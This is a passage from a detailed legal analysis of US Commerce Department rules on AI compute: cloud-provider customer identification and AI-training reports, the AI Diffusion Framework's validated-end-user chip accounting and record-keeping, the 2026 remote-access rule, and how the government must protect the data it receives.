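| Section 7.306(e) | The identification program, the yearly certification and compliance assessments |
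| Preamble | All of these, and the duties concerning foreign resellers |

The four versions differ in practice on whether Commerce could still assess an exempt provider and how far the provider remained responsible for its resellers. All four kept the duty to report AI training. An exempt provider would therefore not have had to find out who its foreign customers were, but would have had to report a customer's full identity if it learned that the customer was training a large model. This was probably workable for a contract worth many millions of dollars, since few companies sell on that scale to customers they don't know.

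The Secretary would have given weight to whether the provider had joined a consortium for "privacy-preserving data sharing and analytics", though membership was not required. The consortium was meant to let companies compare signs of abuse without showing one another their customer lists. For example, two providers could each convert the cryptocurrency wallet addresses used by suspicious customers into scrambled codes and compare only the codes. A match would show that the same wallet had paid for accounts at both companies. The consortium was also meant to give small providers tools and expertise they could not afford alone.

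BIS did not say who would set up or run the consortium. Either industry or the government could have run the environment for testing the consortium's methods. Depending on the design, a new organization might have held data derived from many providers' customer records, and the draft set no specific rules for how long that organization could keep the data.

BIS also asked whether good management of event logs, the automatic records of activity on a provider's systems and network, could help a provider earn an exemption. Requiring these logs would have left investigators some evidence when an exempt provider kept no customer files. The Institute for Security and Technology and the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that share information about attacks, were studying what a deterrence program should contain. Exempt providers would still have had to notify Commerce each year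 of changes to their programs.

### Penalties

A provider could have violated the proposed rule by failing to file a certification or an AI training report, by running no identification program, or by making a false statement to Commerce. The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For AI training, twice the transaction value would usually have been far greater. A provider that failed to report a $140 million contract could have owed $280 million, while the maximum fine for ignoring the 2024 survey was $10,000.

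Before imposing a civil penalty, Commerce had to explain the alleged violation and give the provider 30 days to contest it. A willful violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

Penalties on this scale would have encouraged providers to report every doubtful case. But each unnecessary report would have given the government the identity and payment details of a customer the rule did not cover, and might have violated the Stored Communications Act. Clear technical conditions would have mostly prevented this dilemma.

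### Where the proposal stands

Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule after the comment period. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted. No formal withdrawal is known either. Without a final rule, no provider has owed Commerce a certification or an AI training report under these sections. BIS also expected to give providers up to a year to comply after issuing a final rule.

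Trump's revocation of Biden's order removed the mandate for the AI training reports. BIS had not listed that order among the regulation's legal authorities, so the list would need no correction. BIS did list the 2021 order on customer identification, but that order does not mention AI training. A new instruction from the president would give BIS a much stronger legal basis for reviving the training reports.

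In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a different approach to foreigners who use American chips remotely. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the new rule is meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by renting computers in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a license if it knows that its advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, other arms-embargoed countries or Macau. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The 2024 proposal would have covered customers from every foreign country, including allies, but a provider that reported a training run could have let it continue. Under the 2026 rule, BIS can refuse the license and block the supply of chips.

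## Keeping and reporting data center records under the AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework, which BIS issued in January 2025, focused on hardware, whereas the proposed cloud rule was mostly about customers. A data center operator that accepted the framework's conditions had to report twice a year where its advanced chips were, keep its compliance records for five years, and let BIS inspect its records and buildings. The cloud proposal would have required firms to keep customer files for two years.

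### One approval in place of many licenses

When an exporter applies for a license, BIS reviews a particular sale to a particular buyer. Under the validated end user (VEU) program, which dates from 2007 and first served civilian companies in China, BIS reviews the buyer once, and suppliers can then ship to it for as long as it meets the conditions. BIS opened the program to data centers on 2 October 2024 with a rule titled *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Operators in countries where advanced chips required a license could then apply for VEU status as a faster route.

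In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the license requirement for advanced chips to every destination. It also split data center VEU status into two forms, based on a list of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan and the United Kingdom.

- A universal validated end user (UVEU) had its headquarters in a listed country. A single authorization let it build data centers almost anywhere.
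- A national validated end user (NVEU) could build only in the locations its authorization specified. This was the form open to companies from unlisted countries such as Brazil, provided that their government had an arrangement with the United States.

Neither form allowed data centers in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and companies based there could not apply. If either government ended its arrangement with the other, BIS could revoke the status of the NVEUs concerned and stop UVEUs from operating in that country, even if the companies had broken no condition of their approval.

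The status was voluntary, but the worldwide license requirement made it hard for a large operator to do without it. Without the status, a company planning many large sites abroad would have had to apply for licenses and wait for BIS to decide on them. A small operator could rely on a license exception for limited amounts of computing power.

### What an applicant had to disclose

BIS set out the conditions in Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the Export Administration Regulations. An applicant needed a track record of, or at least a credible plan for, running large data centers securely, obeying US export law and respecting human rights. It also could not have ties, including joint research, to the military and intelligence users that the regulations restrict. This condition extended to parent companies, subsidiaries and their staff.

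The applicant had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment made by companies from Macau or the embargoed countries. It also had to remove equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, lists as security risks. The applicant therefore had to disclose its supply chain to BIS before it received any chips under the program.

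Applicants, including foreign ones, also had to follow the US outbound investment rules, which restrict US investment in sensitive Chinese technology. A French operator with a stake in a Chinese AI company might have had to notify BIS of the stake in its application, although an ordinary French investor did not have to notify the US government. BIS judged foreign ownership and influence by criteria taken from the rules for contractors that handle classified information, and added others, including the applicant's finances, its key managers and any record of unauthorized technology transfers.

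### Records to keep for five years

Paragraph 11 of the supplement required a VEU to keep "all records in conjunction with these conditions" for five years. The phrase covers the reports a VEU sent, as well as purchase records, customer checks, staff vetting and whatever else the company needed to show that it had complied.

BIS did not say when the five years began. Part 762, the general record-keeping part of the same regulations, counts five years from the latest of several events, such as the export, a known reexport or the end of the transaction. BIS amended part 762 when it issued the framework, and it would make sense to count the five years the same way here. Even so, a VEU that received a chip in March 2025 and never moved it might have discarded the paperwork in March 2030, while the chip was still running and counting toward the company's limits.

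Some of these records would have described training runs. Neither the 2024 survey nor the quarterly proposal set a retention period for such records. A VEU needed permission from BIS to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations outside the listed countries if the model's weights were unpublished. It also needed permission to rent out computing power for training such a model to a company based outside those countries. A VEU could fine-tune such a model outside those countries without permission if the fine-tuning took no more than 25 percent of the operations in the original training.

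For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the allowance was 5 × 10²⁵. To show it had stayed within this limit, the VEU needed operation counts for both the original training run and the fine-tuning. If a different company had trained the model, the count for the original run had to come from that company. BIS did not say whether to add successive rounds of fine-tuning together. Three rounds of 4 × 10²⁵ operations would each fall within the allowance, but combined they would exceed it, at 60 percent of the operations used in the original training.

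Paragraph 15 required a VEU to "generate logs and other records of usage", including the use of fine-tuning tools and of third-party application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program use another. It did not specify what each entry should contain. At an assumed billion requests a day, a log of 200 bytes per request would fill about 365 terabytes in five years, which a large operator could store easily. Including the text of every exchange, at an assumed 10,000 bytes each, would increase that to about 18,000 terabytes and capture much private material. The phrase "accountability for usage" suggests the shorter log, with enough detail to show who used what and when.

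The same paragraph required VEUs to monitor how fast data left any system that gave access to the weights of the most advanced closed models. Where the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the VEU had to restrict access to a narrow, well-defined API. For weights that fill two terabytes, the limit works out at:

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (1.58 × 10⁷ seconds in six months) ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

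That is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. The operator would have had to review each connection, decide how much data it legitimately needed to carry, and monitor whether it carried more. Since these reviews and measurements were evidence of compliance, the five-year rule would have covered them too.

### Counting chips every February and August

On 1 February and 1 August each year, a VEU had to send BIS and other agencies a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" for itself, its parent companies and its subsidiaries. BIS needed this because it let UVEUs build abroad without individual licenses but limited how much of their computing power could leave the United States and its allies. For an American UVEU that owned 400,000 identical chips, the limits would have been:

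| Where the chips are | Largest share allowed | Largest number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere outside the United States | 50 percent | 200,000 |
| All unlisted countries together | 25 percent | 100,000 |
| Any one unlisted country | 7 percent | 28,000 |

Chips in Brazil counted toward all three limits, but chips in Japan counted only toward the first. A company with 100,000 chips in unlisted countries could therefore put only another 100,000 in allied ones. It would also have had to spread the first 100,000 across at least four unlisted countries, because three countries at the maximum could hold only 84,000.

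A shipping document could not show whether a company was within these limits. If a supplier sent 5,000 chips to Brazil, the delivery was lawful if the company already had 20,000 there, but not if it had 25,000. If the company owned only 300,000 chips in all, the limit for one country would be 21,000, and the delivery would be unlawful even if the company had 20,000 in Brazil. BIS had given up much of its view of individual shipments by granting VEU status, but it would have learned their totals from the accounting.

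BIS also asked for the types of chips, because the percentages applied to computing power. Export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 comes out the same at either precision:

990 × 16 = 15,840 at 16-bit precision

1,980 × 8 = 15,840 at 8-bit precision

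For chips like this one, using TPP avoids the problem in the quarterly proposal, where the choice of precision could determine whether a cluster was reportable. TPP also gives more weight to faster chips. If 100,000 of the company's 400,000 chips were a newer type with 2.5 times the TPP, the company would own the equivalent of 550,000 older chips. It could then have put 38,500 older chips, or 15,400 newer ones, in one unlisted country.

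The accounting had to cover chips lost, damaged, broken, moved or resold, because a company's limits fell when it owned fewer chips. If the company with 400,000 identical chips scrapped 40,000 in Texas, its limit for any one unlisted country would drop from 28,000 to 25,200. A site in Brazil with 28,000 chips would then be above the 7 percent limit without having received any new ones. It is unclear whether this would have been a violation, since paragraph 6 prohibited a UVEU from transferring or installing more than its share, but the company could not have added chips in Brazil.

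BIS said it would measure the 50 percent limit on the reporting dates. Read literally, this allowed an American company to have 55 percent of its computing power abroad in April if it brought the share down by August. The other two limits contain no such wording and seem to have applied every day, but BIS would have received a full count only twice a year.

### A probable drafting error in paragraph 10(a)

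Paragraph 10(a) seems to leave out the countries where the 25 and 7 percent limits applied. It required a VEU to report the advanced chips it had purchased, transferred and installed, but covered installed chips only "in destinations except" Macau, the embargoed countries and "countries not listed" as allies. Those exceptions leave only the listed allies. On this reading, a company had to itemize the chips installed in its data centers in Japan but not those in Brazil.

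Paragraph 10(b) required a breakdown of the VEU's total computing power everywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries. The breakdown therefore included computing power in Brazil and chips that had arrived but were still in their boxes.

The difference matters for a company that has broken a limit. Suppose an American UVEU has 230,000 identical chips in the United States, 90,000 in Japan, 60,000 in Brazil and 20,000 in Kenya. Under the literal reading of 10(a), it itemizes the 320,000 chips in the United States and Japan. Under 10(b), it reports the computing power of all 400,000. BIS can work out from the two reports that 80,000 chips, or 20 percent of the total, are in unlisted countries, which is within the 25 percent limit. It cannot work out that 60,000 of them are in Brazil, more than twice the number allowed.

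Other wording in paragraph 10 would probably have filled the gap. The paragraph begins by calling for a complete accounting of each facility, and the "breakdown" in 10(b) may have meant a breakdown by country. The exclusion in 10(a) seems to apply only to installed chips, so the company might still have had to report the transfers that brought chips to Brazil.

The most likely explanation is that BIS included the word "not" in 10(a) by mistake. In paragraph 12, BIS referred to unlisted countries as destinations "except" Macau, the embargoed countries "or those listed" as allies. Without the "not", 10(a) would describe the same group. The company would then itemize its chips in the countries with the tightest limits, and its worldwide total would let BIS calculate the percentages. To check the 50 percent limit, BIS would still have needed 10(b) to separate the United States from Japan.

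### Reports triggered by events

Several events required a VEU to contact BIS between the two yearly accountings.

| Event | Who had to report | Deadline in the supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to move chips between countries under the authorization, or to build or equip a data center in a new country | UVEUs | 60 days in advance |
| Theft, loss or tampering under the shipment security plan | All VEUs | 30 days |
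| Failure to meet any condition | All VEUs | None |
| Joint venture or other cooperation with a company from Macau or an embargoed country, or with a party on a US blacklist | All VEUs | None |
| Ownership stake in the VEU, or loan to it, held by such a company or party | All VEUs | None |

A UVEU that planned to move 3,000 chips from Malaysia to Brazil on 1 September had to notify BIS by 3 July. BIS could then require a license or impose further conditions. Its two proposals on training runs would have given it no comparable chance to intervene.

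The notice covered only transfers within the company. If a chipmaker delivered new chips to the UVEU's existing site in Brazil on 2 February, the UVEU did not have to report them until the accounting of 1 August. If the delivery took the site over the 7 percent limit, the UVEU had to report a failed condition, but that duty had no deadline and relied on the company to notice and admit the breach.

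That duty also covered even minor failures. VEUs had to vet staff, keep windows out of server rooms, and have either round-the-clock guard patrols or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. Read literally, the rules required a company to tell BIS if guards took 16 minutes to answer an alarm. Reporting every such lapse would have made the important ones harder to find, and BIS offered no guidance on which to leave out.

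BIS placed the rule on theft in a paragraph on the security of shipments, next to a duty to inspect chips on arrival. The 30-day deadline therefore probably did not apply if a thief took chips from a data center a year after installation. BIS might first have learned of such a theft from the next accounting, as a loss. The supplement also did not say whether the 30 days ran from the theft or from its discovery, which could be weeks apart when a shipment crosses an ocean.

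The ownership reports would have been the hardest to get right. BIS exempted investments below 1 percent or $1 million, "whichever is lower", in companies whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a listed country. For any company worth more than $100 million, the lower limit was $1 million. A company worth $3 trillion would therefore have had to report a Chinese fund's $2 million stake, which is less than a ten-thousandth of 1 percent of the company.

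A company that size often does not know who such a shareholder is. Brokers hold shares for their customers, and US securities law generally requires investors to identify themselves publicly only when they own more than 5 percent. BIS also required companies to add together the stakes of investors who had informally agreed to act together, and those investors would have had a strong incentive to hide the agreement. A fixed percentage that matched existing disclosure rules would have produced fewer reports, but companies could have prepared them.

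### Inspections and outside assessors

A VEU had to produce its records when BIS asked for them, "whether through an end use check or otherwise". An end-use check is usually a visit by officials to confirm that exported goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as agreed. The VEU also had to cooperate with audits of its records and facilities.

This power was broader than the one in BIS's cloud proposal, and it would have let inspectors compare the chip accounting with the racks in the building. But the supplement set no deadline for producing records and did not say how often BIS would audit.

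A third party would have examined the VEU's security every year. BIS required data centers to follow a NIST catalog of security controls at a level consistent with "FedRAMP High", the strictest level in the government's program for approving commercial cloud services for its own use. An assessor accredited by that program, who had already certified a cloud provider at that level, had to attest to the data center's compliance. BIS added nine controls by name, including continuous guards and tests in which someone tries to break into the building.

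The VEU had to make the yearly attestation "available to BIS", which could mean sending it every year or keeping it ready for a request. The second meaning is more likely, because the paragraph on the chip accounting plainly required the VEU to report to BIS on fixed dates. The assessor would presumably have kept working papers about the data center's weaknesses, and these would be valuable to a thief or a foreign intelligence service. Supplement No. 10 set no retention period for these papers and no deadline for destroying them.

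BIS required the assessor's attestation only for the security controls, not for the chip counts, so a company could have passed its yearly assessment and still filed a false accounting. Nobody outside the company had to verify the counts unless BIS audited it.

The main sanction for noncompliance was losing VEU status, in one country or worldwide. BIS could also deny chip allocations and export licenses, on top of other penalties under US law. For a company that needed a steady supply of chips, these measures were a far greater threat than a fine.

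### From publication to rescission

Most of the framework had a compliance date of 15 May 2025, but BIS gave companies until 15 January 2026 to comply with three paragraphs of Supplement No. 10: paragraph 14 on baseline security and outside assessors, paragraph 15 on usage logs and the protection of weights, and paragraph 18 on staff vetting. If a company had gained VEU status in June 2025, its first chip accounting would have been due on 1 August, more than five months before it would have had to keep usage logs.

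On 13 May 2025, two days before the general compliance date, Commerce announced that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the framework. The first reporting date after the compliance date was still eleven weeks away, so no company's chip accounting could have come due while BIS was prepared to enforce the duty. In November 2026, BIS stated that the framework "has never been enforced".

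The supplement bound only companies that BIS had approved as UVEUs or NVEUs. There is no public sign that BIS approved any company or received a chip accounting from one. After the announcement, a company had little reason to accept the conditions, since BIS was no longer enforcing the worldwide license requirement that made the status so valuable.

The framework legally remained in effect until Commerce finished rescinding it, as GAO, the congressional auditor, confirmed in a decision of 12 May 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO to examine the announcement in November 2025. Commerce argued that it had only explained how it would use its enforcement discretion and begun rescinding the framework. GAO found that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress, because it suspended licensing, reporting and compliance requirements in practice. GAO compared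 the announcement to a regulator's decision to stop requiring certain credit unions to report their income from overdraft fees.

This left companies to make what the law firm Pillsbury called risk-based decisions about compliance. They could ignore the framework and trust that no later official would enforce it for the period when it was in the regulations. They also had to work out which older chip controls still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed in guidance that a 2023 license requirement still covered foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other embargoed countries.

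BIS sent the White House a rule on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). According to the government's regulatory agenda, the planned rule would rescind portions of the framework and introduce a more streamlined one. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations checked on 26 August 2026, still contains all 19 paragraphs, including the error in 10(a).

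BIS announced on 19 November 2026, in its interim final rule on remote access to chips, that it was formally rescinding the regulations that implemented the framework. Those regulations include Supplement No. 10, whose source note traces the text to the rule of 15 January 2025. Morrison Foerster identified two surviving parts of the framework: a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a control on foreign-made chips. Neither preserves the supplement's reporting duties.

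It is less certain whether the original data center status of October 2024 survives. BIS's summary mentions only the January 2025 regulations, so BIS may have restored the earlier version. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports that BIS removed the data center VEU provisions from section 748.15. If so, neither the original status nor its two later forms remain.

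### The controls that replaced it

The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issued it. The rule sets no worldwide percentage limits, but it requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the sender of the chips files reports. Gayed says the first monthly reporting cycle starts on 1 December 2026.

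These monthly reports come from whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, whereas Supplement No. 10 required the data center operator to account for them. A supplier knows what it shipped to a site in Brazil, but it may never learn that 500 of the chips later failed or that the operator moved 2,000 to another country. Paragraph 10(b) would have required the operator to include those changes in its next accounting. The monthly reports should show shipments sooner, but they are less reliable for determining how many working chips a site contains.

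The new rule also covers the rental of computing power more directly. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. The supplement worked around that position by making limits on cloud training a condition of a voluntary status. Since November 2026, an operator may need a license if it starts renting significant computing power to companies from Macau or an embargoed country after its chips have arrived, even if it had no part in exporting them.

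To know whether it needs that license, an operator has to find out where each customer's ultimate parent is headquartered and how much computing power the operator provides to all such customers combined. Morrison Foerster notes that the total can include several data centers if they share work as a unified whole. BIS expects data centers to thoroughly investigate who owns their customers. Operators that were above the limit before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a license to continue the service.

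## How the government had to protect, share and keep what it received

Once a company had sent its answers to Commerce, it no longer controlled who read them. The Defense Production Act limited what BIS could do with survey answers and would have done the same for quarterly reports. Export control law protected what data center operators filed. The proposed cloud rule was based on a law with no confidentiality clause. As far as the public record shows, the government received answers only through the January 2024 survey.

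### Confidentiality under the Defense Production Act

Section 705(d) of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, protects information if the president considers it confidential or if the company supplying it asks for confidential treatment. Officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". BIS applied this protection in section 702.3 of its survey regulations, which makes every survey answer confidential. In its September 2024 proposal, BIS promised the same protection for quarterly reports.

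The Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS, decides whether to release the answers the agency collects. When BIS issued part 702 in 2015, it explained in the Federal Register that the president's power to make this decision had passed to the Secretary of Commerce and then to the Under Secretary.

If a developer reported that its model gave real help with biological weapons, the Under Secretary could plausibly decide that withholding the result from public health officials would harm the national defense, which the Act defines to include homeland security. The Under Secretary would have no such ground for releasing a result showing that the model often gave bad tax advice, even if many people relied on the model.

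Anyone who willfully breaks the ban faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, the same maximum penalty as a company that willfully ignores a survey. An official who exposes the information through carelessness, such as by leaving a laptop on a train, commits no crime under this clause, although the company could lose just as much.

BIS's definition of "confidential", which still appeared in eCFR's *Definitions* in mid-2026, refers only to the Act's ban on disclosure. The word is also the name of the lowest level of classified information, but BIS does not use it in that sense. An official therefore does not need a security clearance to read a survey answer unless the government classifies the material separately.

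Section 702.3 has no rules on encryption, access logs or deletion. General federal information security law applies instead, and it usually sets a baseline of "moderate" confidentiality for unclassified information protected by statute. BIS later told approved data center operators to protect advanced model weights at the "high" level. So BIS could have met the baseline while storing a description of a developer's defenses less securely than operators had to store the weights.

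### Public records requests

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, if that statute leaves the agency no discretion, sets particular criteria for withholding, or refers to particular types of information. Statutes enacted since October 2009 must also cite the exemption. Section 705(d) does not mention FOIA, but it is much older, so this requirement does not apply to it.

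A requester could object that the president may deem anything confidential, which looks like the open-ended discretion that Exemption 3 is meant to exclude. This objection is weaker when the company has asked for confidentiality, because officials must then withhold the information unless the national defense test allows its release. BIS thought such requests were probably redundant because it treats all answers as confidential, but a careful company would still have made one.

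BIS could also have relied on Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies at least where the owner normally keeps commercial information private and the government has promised to keep it private. Training plans and descriptions of security measures would usually qualify.

These protections cover what companies submit. They give BIS little reason to withhold the blank questionnaire or the number of companies that answered it, because neither reveals what any company wrote.

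Published totals are riskier because BIS thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If two companies reported clusters and BIS published a combined capacity of 2.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, a company with 1.4 × 10²⁰ could subtract its own figure and learn that the other had 1.2 × 10²⁰.

### Whether other agencies could read the answers

The words "published or disclosed" leave it unclear whether BIS could pass a company's answers to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency. "Disclosed" must cover something that "published" does not, but that could be any transfer outside BIS or only a private leak, for example to a competitor.

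The history of section 705 supports the second reading. In 1953 Congress added a paragraph that barred disclosure of data held by the Office of Price Stabilization, a Korean War agency, "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress and the Justice Department. It repealed that paragraph in 1992. The general clause has never contained such wording, which suggests that Congress did not mean the clause to keep information from other agencies.

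The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* reached a similar conclusion about an earlier export control law, whose confidentiality clause it found protected trade information from the public but did not stop Commerce from giving it to other federal agencies. The opinion concerned a different statute, so it is only an analogy.

BIS ordinarily conducts industrial studies at the request of other agencies and chooses the survey recipients with them. A requesting agency that could see none of the answers would have to rely entirely on BIS's conclusions. Sharing within the government was therefore probably lawful. The criminal penalty applies to "any person", so an official at a second agency who leaked an answer could also be prosecuted.

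Section 705(d) does not mention Congress either. If a committee had asked for the survey answers, BIS would have had no express instruction to hand them over or to refuse.

### "Extremely sensitive" data and an email address

In its September 2024 Federal Register proposal, BIS called the information it would collect "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. Under the same proposal, companies would send their quarterly notices to an ordinary email address.

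The notices would have been short, and BIS could choose a safer method for the detailed answers. But even a short notice could reveal a very large training run months before it started. Competitors and investors would want to know that, as would a foreign intelligence service choosing which developer to hack.

Email providers commonly encrypt messages on their way between servers, but anyone who breaks into the sender's or recipient's mailbox can usually read them. This happened at Commerce in 2023, when hackers linked to China broke into the email of Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce. The federal Cyber Safety Review Board described the breach in a report published five months before the proposal. A website with secure logins would have been a better choice than email. BIS already used one for export license applications, and its guide to industrial surveys describes an electronic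 system for answering them.

Some public comments proposed changes that would have given BIS more data to protect. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed questions about clusters that would have added their locations and security measures. Chaudhry proposed a registry of large chip collections, which would have put the locations of much of the country's AI hardware in a single government file that a thief could have used as a list of targets.

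BIS also let commenters mark parts of their submissions as business confidential, so a developer could have explained what it feared losing without telling the public. BIS may therefore have received unpublished advice on storage.

BIS never answered the comments, because it never issued a final rule. The Act gave it at least one alternative to building a large store of secrets. Section 705 allows officials to inspect records and premises, so BIS could have read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices and taken away only a brief note of its findings. A hacker who broke into BIS would then have found much less. But companies had no duty to keep the originals and might have deleted them before BIS wanted a second look.

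### What would have bound Commerce under the cloud rule

The proposed cloud rule would have required providers to limit access to their customer files, but those limits would not have applied to Commerce. The proposal was based on IEEPA, an emergency powers law that lets the government demand records and reports but has no equivalent of section 705(d).

The nearest substitute was a confidentiality regulation then in part 7 of title 15, which covered nonpublic material filed with the Secretary under that part. Commerce had written it for its rules on foreign technology in American communications networks. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to put the cloud rule in part 7 as well, so the regulation, as worded, would also have covered the cloud providers' certifications and AI training reports.

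That section bars public release except where the law requires it. It allows Commerce to give material to Congress, use it in legal proceedings, and share it with other US agencies or allied governments as far as national security requires. A report on a developer in Jakarta could therefore have gone from a cloud provider to Commerce, and then to the FBI or an allied intelligence service, without the developer's knowledge.

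Commerce could have changed this protection by amending its own regulations. The protection would also have been weaker against FOIA requests than one set by statute, because Exemption 3 requires an act of Congress. Commerce would have had to rely mainly on Exemption 4 for business information and Exemption 6 for personal details such as a foreign researcher's home address.

Officials would still have had to obey the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. A convicted employee loses their job and can be imprisoned for up to one year. The Privacy Act would have added little protection, because it covers only US citizens and permanent residents, and the training reports concerned foreign customers.

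BIS could have written a confidentiality section specifically for the cloud rule. The training reports would have contained payment details, access logs and records of security breaches, so disclosure could have harmed the customers as much as the companies that answered the survey.

### Chip accountings under export control law

Congress gave BIS clearer instructions about export control records. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* requires officials to withhold information that companies submit in connection with an authorization or a "recordkeeping or reporting requirement". This covered an operator's application for validated end user (VEU) status, its twice-yearly chip accounting, and any records it produced for an inspection.

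| Who might see a chip accounting | Condition in the statute |
|---|---|
| The public | The Secretary of Commerce determines that release is in the national interest |
| Agencies that enforce export controls | Officials must pass on relevant information, while protecting intelligence and law enforcement sources |
| Other federal agencies | Case by case, for licensing or enforcement information |
| Congressional committees with jurisdiction | The chair or the senior minority member asks for it |
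| GAO, the congressional auditor | Under its usual audit powers |

The "national interest" test is broader than the Defense Production Act's test. If an operator had put too many chips in one country, the Secretary could have published that fact to warn others without having to find that secrecy was harming the national defense.

The statute also gives Congress a right, not mentioned in section 705(d), to obtain the information on request. The senior minority member of a committee can make the request, so the president's party could not have blocked it. Committee members may not reveal information that a company submitted in confidence unless the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

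Unlike section 705(d), the clause refers directly to FOIA's Exemption 3. In 1987, a federal appeals court allowed Commerce to use an older clause for the same purpose, upholding its refusal to identify the holders of certain export licenses (the case is available from Justia). Commerce had argued that the names, combined with other available information, could reveal competitive secrets.

In paragraph 10 of Supplement No. 10, BIS required an operator to send its accounting to "BIS and other agencies". Normally BIS would receive the data and then decide whether to share it. Under this wording, other agencies would have received it directly, so BIS might never have made the case-by-case decision in the statute. BIS did not name the other agencies, but the most likely ones were the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which sit with Commerce on the committee that reviews VEU applications.

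Direct reporting would have let a Defense Department analyst see changes in chip locations without waiting for BIS. It would also have created several complete copies of a document showing where a company kept its most valuable hardware. The ban on public release applied to every copy, because it depends on why the company submitted the information, not on which agency holds it. But the supplement set no common standard for storing the copies, so a hacker could have obtained the information by breaching whichever agency protected it least.

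Anything filed under the supplement kept its statutory protection after BIS decided to rescind the supplement in November 2026. The same statutory clause protects the monthly reports that exporters file under the new chip rule.

### If the Defense Production Act expires

The export control statute has no expiry date, but most of the Defense Production Act does, including section 705, under the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter*. This affects companies that answered the survey because section 705 also contains the promise of confidentiality.

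Most of the Act's powers expired on 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. In November, Congress moved the expiry date to 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In December, it moved the date again, to 30 September 2026, according to the Service's 2026 report of the same title. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a Service report from August 2026, describes a House bill that would extend the Act to 2031.

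The president's power to obtain information outlasts the Act by two years, so it would have continued until 30 September 2028 if the Act had expired for good in 2026. The confidentiality paragraph has no matching extension, but it is better read as lasting equally long, because it would make little sense for Congress to let officials demand information for two more years without having to protect it.

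The legal protection is less clear after the Act expires. An official who leaked an answer before expiry could still be tried afterwards, but the Act has no similar provision for later leaks. Its clause on unfinished business covers contracts and loan guarantees but not confidential information.

An earlier lapse in export control law shows how courts might respond. The Export Administration Act expired in 1994, and requesters argued that its confidentiality clause had expired too. Congress revived the law in 2000, and federal appeals courts sided with Commerce in 2001 and 2003, relying largely on evidence that Congress wanted the information to stay confidential. A court might treat survey answers the same way, but companies would be safer if Congress stated that section 705(d) continues to protect information the government already holds. Even if section 705(d) did not apply, Exemption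 4 and the Trade Secrets Act would provide some protection.

### What happened to the survey answers

Under federal records law, a document that an agency receives in the course of public business and keeps as evidence of its work is a federal record. Completed questionnaires fit that description whatever happens to the order that prompted them, so Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not entitle companies to get their answers back or allow BIS to throw them away.

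An agency may destroy or give away such records only as the law allows, normally under a schedule approved by the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives. A schedule sets how long the agency must keep each type of record and whether the record eventually goes to the Archives. If no schedule covers a record, the agency must treat it as permanent until one does. Willfully and unlawfully destroying a record is a crime punishable by up to three years in prison.

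How long BIS must keep the survey answers depends on how it classified the files. BIS may already have been free to delete them if it treated them as ordinary survey responses with a short retention period, but they could end up in the National Archives if it treated them as part of a historically important program. BIS has not published which schedule it applied.

In September 2024, BIS told companies that had completed the survey that they would need to report only additions and changes to the activities they had already reported. BIS therefore had to keep the original answers for comparison. This was the last clear public sign that it was relying on them. Trump revoked the order four months later, and neither the revocation nor his follow-up order mentioned the answers.

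Commerce has not said publicly whether it kept, shared or deleted the answers. The legal default is that they remain in its files. BIS also remains free to use them in other studies of the defense industry.

Old answers could affect a new survey, because BIS is not allowed to ask for data it already has if that data is adequate. An AI developer that received another questionnaire could point to its 2024 answers, but BIS could reply that their information about plans and clusters is too old to describe the current industry.

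## Comparing the rules: records reported twice and records no one had to keep

The table shows what a firm had to do, or would have had to do, with each kind of record under the four sets of duties.

| Record | January 2024 survey | Quarterly proposal | Cloud proposal | Diffusion Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
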